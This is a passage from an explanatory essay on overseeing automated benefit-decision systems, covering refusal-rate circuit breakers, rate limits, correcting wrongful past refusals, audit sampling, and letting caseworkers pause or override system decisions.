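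A benefits agency could build a similar circuit breaker. If it normally refuses 20% of claims, its software could stop issuing refusals whenever more than 250 of the last 1,000 decisions were refusals. Chance alone would rarely produce that many, because the standard deviation is about 13. If a fault doubled the refusal rate to 40%, the halt would come after about 250 decisions, or 18 minutes at 20,000 decisions a day. But if the fault made the system refuse everyone in a group that makes up 1% of claimants, refusals would rise only from about 200 to 208 per 1,000, and the circuit breaker would not trip.

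With a rate limit, overseers cap the number of actions a system takes instead of monitoring the results. Australia's welfare department went from checking about 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 Robodebt notices a week. If it had been allowed to double its weekly number only after an audit of the last batch, it would have needed about six clean audits to reach 20,000 a week.

Halts can also do harm. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide circuit breakers that paused trading for 15 minutes when shares fell 5% and ended it for the day at 7%. Regulators dropped them after four trading days, during which the market closed early twice. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt. If a benefits agency halts its system, people who need money may have to wait. The agency could stop only refusals, as in the example, and let approvals continue.

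Somebody also has to know what to do when an alarm goes off, and participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that this was often unclear. An organisation using AI agents may also lack the authority to act. Reid and colleagues point out that it controls its own agents but not the agents of other organisations they deal with. It can stop its own side of a transaction, but it needs an agreement with the other organisations to stop theirs.

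### Correcting past decisions

Stopping a faulty system does not help the people it has already refused. To find them, the agency must have recorded the data behind each decision and the version of the software that made it. If the software uses a language model, the agency should also keep the original answer, because the model may give a different one if it is run again.

Suppose the agency learns that its system counts wages from bankrupt employers as income even if the workers never received them. It can compare its refusals with the public register of bankrupt companies to find every claimant who might be affected, including those who never complained. The register does not show who went unpaid, so staff still have to ask the claimants. The agency should then pay what it owes without making each person appeal. If it overpaid some people because of the fault, correcting only their future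 payments may be fairer than demanding back money they received in good faith and have already spent.

The agency cannot reverse some losses. A back payment does not return a flat to someone who has been evicted. This is a reason to hold serious decisions for a few days before they take effect.

### The case unlike the rest

In that example, the agency first had to learn about the unpaid wages. If 20 of its 100,000 claimants each year have a bankrupt employer who reported wages but never paid them, a random audit of 300 cases has a 6% chance of including any of those 20. The agency would have to audit about 14,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

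Even then, an auditor who compared the decision with the tax record would mark it correct. An auditor who phoned the worker would discover the mistake, but one error in 300 cases would look like an excellent result. Auditors should therefore find out why each error happened as well as counting it. The other tools would probably miss her too, because her file looks too ordinary to be flagged for review by a risk score, and 20 wrongful refusals a year are far too few to trigger a halt.

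People who oversee a whole system look for patterns, so they can miss a person whose circumstances are rare. An official who speaks to that person is much more likely to notice those circumstances.

### Room for local judgement

Organisations can use what such an official learns without letting everyone decide as they like. In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the production line stops if they cannot fix it quickly. A benefits official could similarly be allowed to pause a refusal for a few days, phone the claimant and record what she finds.

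Utah's renewal pilot gives pharmacists something like this. The prescriptions carry a label saying they came from an AI system, and a pharmacist can refer any of them to a physician. In its reply to the medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) added that patients can ask for a physician's review.

Letting every official pause a case is safer than letting every official override the system. Most of the judges in the American bail study did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, whereas an unnecessary pause leads only to a phone call and a short delay. An agency could let any official pause a case, and let her override the system's decision on her own if she has found a relevant fact missing from the record, such as a bank statement with no wages on it. If she only wants to weigh the recorded facts differently, a colleague should have to agree.

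The official should also report her reason to people who can change the rule. If officials in three towns report unpaid wages in the same month, the agency learns of a fault that its audit would almost certainly have missed. Written reasons also expose bad judgement. If a Dutch grants official had been required to write "arrived by car" as his reason for refusing a student, an auditor could have questioned it.

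Staff will not use these powers if doing so gets them into trouble, as happened in Poland's employment service, where some managers banned changes to the algorithm's results. Managers should not treat a high number of pauses as poor performance without looking at the reasons. They also have to give staff enough time to review the claims they pause. If officials paused 2% of 20,000 claims a day and spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 67 hours a day, which would occupy about nine people full time.
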